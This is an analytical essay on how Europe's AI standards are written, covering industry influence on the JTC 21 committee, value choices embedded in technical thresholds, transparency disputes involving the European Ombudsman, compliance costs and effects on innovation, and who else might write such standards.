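Companies have a central role in writing Europe's AI standards. The European Commission's reasons are that companies know how their systems work and will have to apply the standards. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) adds that most people with the necessary expertise already work in industry. Boiler manufacturers helped write an effective safety code, so people with a commercial interest can still write good standards.

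Hennessy and Mügge point out in *European standardization in flux* that standards are also easier to update than laws. They mention a less attractive reason for legislators to delegate: a technical committee can settle sensitive disputes away from the public.

Speed is a weaker argument for leaving the work to these committees. Work on the EU's code of practice began in September 2024 and finished in under ten months, and the drafters published drafts as they went. The comparison is not quite fair, because the code is less detailed than a harmonised standard and has less legal effect. Critics also complained that the drafters gave AI companies privileged access. Still, the code shows that publishing drafts doesn't have to slow the work.

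### Whether industry has captured the committee

Capture happens when an industry steers the rules meant to restrain it. In *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory accuses technology companies of doing this on JTC 21, the committee that CEN and CENELEC set up for AI. By its count, 55% of the committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from universities and 9% represented civil society.

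The European Commission replies with a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee's experts. The two figures may differ partly because they use different definitions. A self-employed consultant could count as independent in one and as a commercial interest in the other. The survey also used a questionnaire, so it may have missed some members.

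Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because the committee's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or employer. The Commission says that even the committee's online document platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. These limits are a good argument for publishing affiliations, whichever figure is closer to the truth.

Organizations other than companies hold some of the important positions. Small Business Standards, an association for smaller firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group that tries to make the committee more inclusive. But ETUC receives only about €366,000 a year from the EU for its work on standards across all fields, and the consumer association ANEC receives €1.37 million. Some large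 technology companies, meanwhile, employ full-time standards experts.

Membership figures show that companies have the opportunity to weaken a standard, but not that they have done so. To find out whether they have, researchers would need to compare successive drafts and see who asked for each change, using documents that the committee keeps confidential.

The Commission also influences the standards, even though a private body writes them. Seven of its officials observe the committee, and the Commission can refuse to give a finished standard legal effect. Hennessy and Mügge found that it had intervened in working-group discussions to an exceptional degree, especially over fundamental rights. They warn that such intervention could damage the legitimacy of European standard-setting. This concern is much more serious when officials override technical judgement than when they settle a question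 about rights.

### Value judgements in technical form

The Ada Lovelace Institute, like Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees, doubts that technical committees should settle questions of value. For example, the EU asked for standards on whether a dataset is "representative", which is partly a mathematical question, partly legal and partly moral.

Fraud detection involves a similar choice. Suppose a government agency uses AI to check a million benefit claims, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. It can choose between two settings:

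| Setting | Fraudulent claims caught | Honest claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag 5% of honest claims | 9,000 | 49,500 |
| Flag 1% of honest claims | 6,000 | 9,900 |

The second setting spares 39,600 honest claimants from suspicion but misses another 3,000 frauds. Engineers can measure this trade-off, but engineering expertise isn't enough to decide which setting is better. That depends on how much harm an investigation does and how much the public should pay to avoid it. A limit of "no more than 5%" in a standard would look like a technical specification, but it would settle this question for the public.

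The European Commission checks that a harmonised standard leaves no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests are reproducible. These checks are sensible because a vague standard is hard to enforce, but if legislators leave a question of values open and then demand precision, the committee writing the standard has to answer it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that a standard could list possible measures of bias without setting a required score. This would stop the committee from making the final decision, but unless a regulator set the score, each developer would choose its own. Medicine is a better model because doctors follow standards that involve value judgements, but drug regulators and courts can still intervene.

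### What happens when nobody writes the standard

In *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, published by Just Security, the law professor Ignacio Cofone argues that developers are already writing the rules by default. If a law requires "adequate" human oversight and no standard defines it, the developer has to decide what is adequate and record its reasoning. When someone later complains, courts and regulators may have little besides that record to judge the system by. Boeing's misjudged safety rating for the 737 MAX shows that accepting a company's own assumptions can be dangerous.

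Cofone gives the example of the Dutch tax authority, which used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. No published standard set an acceptable error rate or defined adequate human review, so nothing outside the agency forced an early correction. A standard might have helped, but only if someone had enforced it. The agency also treated families harshly in ways that a lower error rate would not have fixed.

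Federal guidelines from 1978 set the standard for how American employers can show that a hiring test doesn't discriminate unlawfully. Officials wrote them for paper-and-pencil tests, and neither Congress nor the responsible agency has produced an equivalent for AI. Companies that use AI to hire people are devising their own standards.

Cofone blames the gap partly on a lack of resources and on companies' interest in loose rules, but also on a lack of people who understand both engineering and law. The AI Act, for instance, requires that systems be accurate and that people can oversee them, but it doesn't say what a developer should do if people can't oversee the most accurate system. Cofone wants lawyers and engineers to draft such provisions together from the start.

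Cofone's argument weakens the case for simply taking standards away from industry committees. Without a replacement, each company would define compliance alone, with no input from rivals, consumer groups or officials, which is probably worse than having a flawed committee. But his argument counts equally against a standard so loose that every developer's existing practice meets it. His test is whether a regulator can judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. California's law mostly fails this test because it requires each company to follow its own framework.

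### Secrecy, fees and small companies

The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to them. The European Commission argues that this applies only once it has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal. It treats drafts and minutes as confidential, partly because releasing them could harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

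As a result, even people trying to open up the process can reveal little. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

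In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of their work and is trying to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to press these bodies for more transparency. Her office announced the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

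Her request is reasonable. The public can comment on drafts during a formal enquiry, but by then the committee has made many of the important choices. The Commission's commercial argument is weak for attendance lists and minutes, which standards bodies don't sell, although giving away a nearly finished draft could cost them sales of the standard.

Fees are another barrier. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, finished standards can cost hundreds of pounds and often refer to other standards that also cost money. For a business, the larger expense is usually the staff time needed to comply. A compliance cost of €300,000 would be 15% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in €2 million, but 0.003% for one that takes in €10 billion. A standard can therefore protect large companies even if they had no part in writing it. Free access would help a little, but exemptions or simpler procedures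 for low-risk products would help more.

### Whether standards hinder innovation

In *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets* (2017), Blind, Petersen and Riillo used a survey of German companies to compare how efficiently firms innovated in markets with different levels of uncertainty. In highly uncertain markets, formal standards were associated with more efficient innovation, and regulation with less efficient innovation. In markets with little uncertainty, the results were reversed.

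They explain the pattern partly by how much regulators and companies know. When technology and demand are changing quickly, regulators may know too little to write good rules, while companies can pool their knowledge in a standard. In a settled market, regulators know more, and established companies can use standards to keep competitors out.

AI is a highly uncertain market, so the study gives some support to standards over detailed regulation. But the study covered many industries, with few, if any, firms like today's frontier developers, and it measured innovation rather than safety. Harmonised standards are hard to place in the comparison, because companies write them but the law gives them much of their force.

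Later research has found drawbacks to binding rules. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million Android apps around the time the EU's privacy law took effect. About a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have misused personal data. The law also states many duties in general terms, which small developers may struggle to interpret. A clear technical standard might have reduced that burden, but the study didn't test this.

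Exempting small companies can also discourage innovation. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) estimates that French labour rules for companies with at least 50 employees reduced the country's innovation by more than 5%. Companies just below that size innovated less, apparently to avoid growing past it. The loss was in minor improvements rather than breakthroughs. California's $500 million revenue threshold could have a similar effect, though few AI developers are close to it.

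This research suggests that regulators should avoid fixing technical details too early, and should watch for established companies using standards against newcomers as the market matures. None of it supports a general claim that standards help or harm innovation.

### Who could write them instead

Government AI safety institutes employ technical experts but don't sell AI. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes three groups in which they could work, and rates each one:

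| Participants | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten allied countries and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with others | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A broad range of countries | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for understanding how models work |

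The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they show why one body may not suit every task. The weakest part of the proposal is leaving safety thresholds to the group with the least legitimacy. Thresholds determine how much risk everyone has to accept, including people in countries outside the group. As with a capability ceiling, elected governments could set the limits using measurements from the institutes.

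Many governments aren't ready to check whether AI models meet standards. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from a largely Chinese-led programme, assessed 24 countries and found that most had suitable institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Standards written by public bodies won't achieve much if officials still have to rely on developers to tell them whether a model complies.

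At the 2026 G7 summit, AI companies proposed a common framework in which they would share some oversight responsibilities with governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer if governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable. Enforcement would make the standards more useful, but it would also give companies more to gain from shaping them. Before making the standards binding, governments should therefore settle who takes part, who pays the participants and what the public can see.
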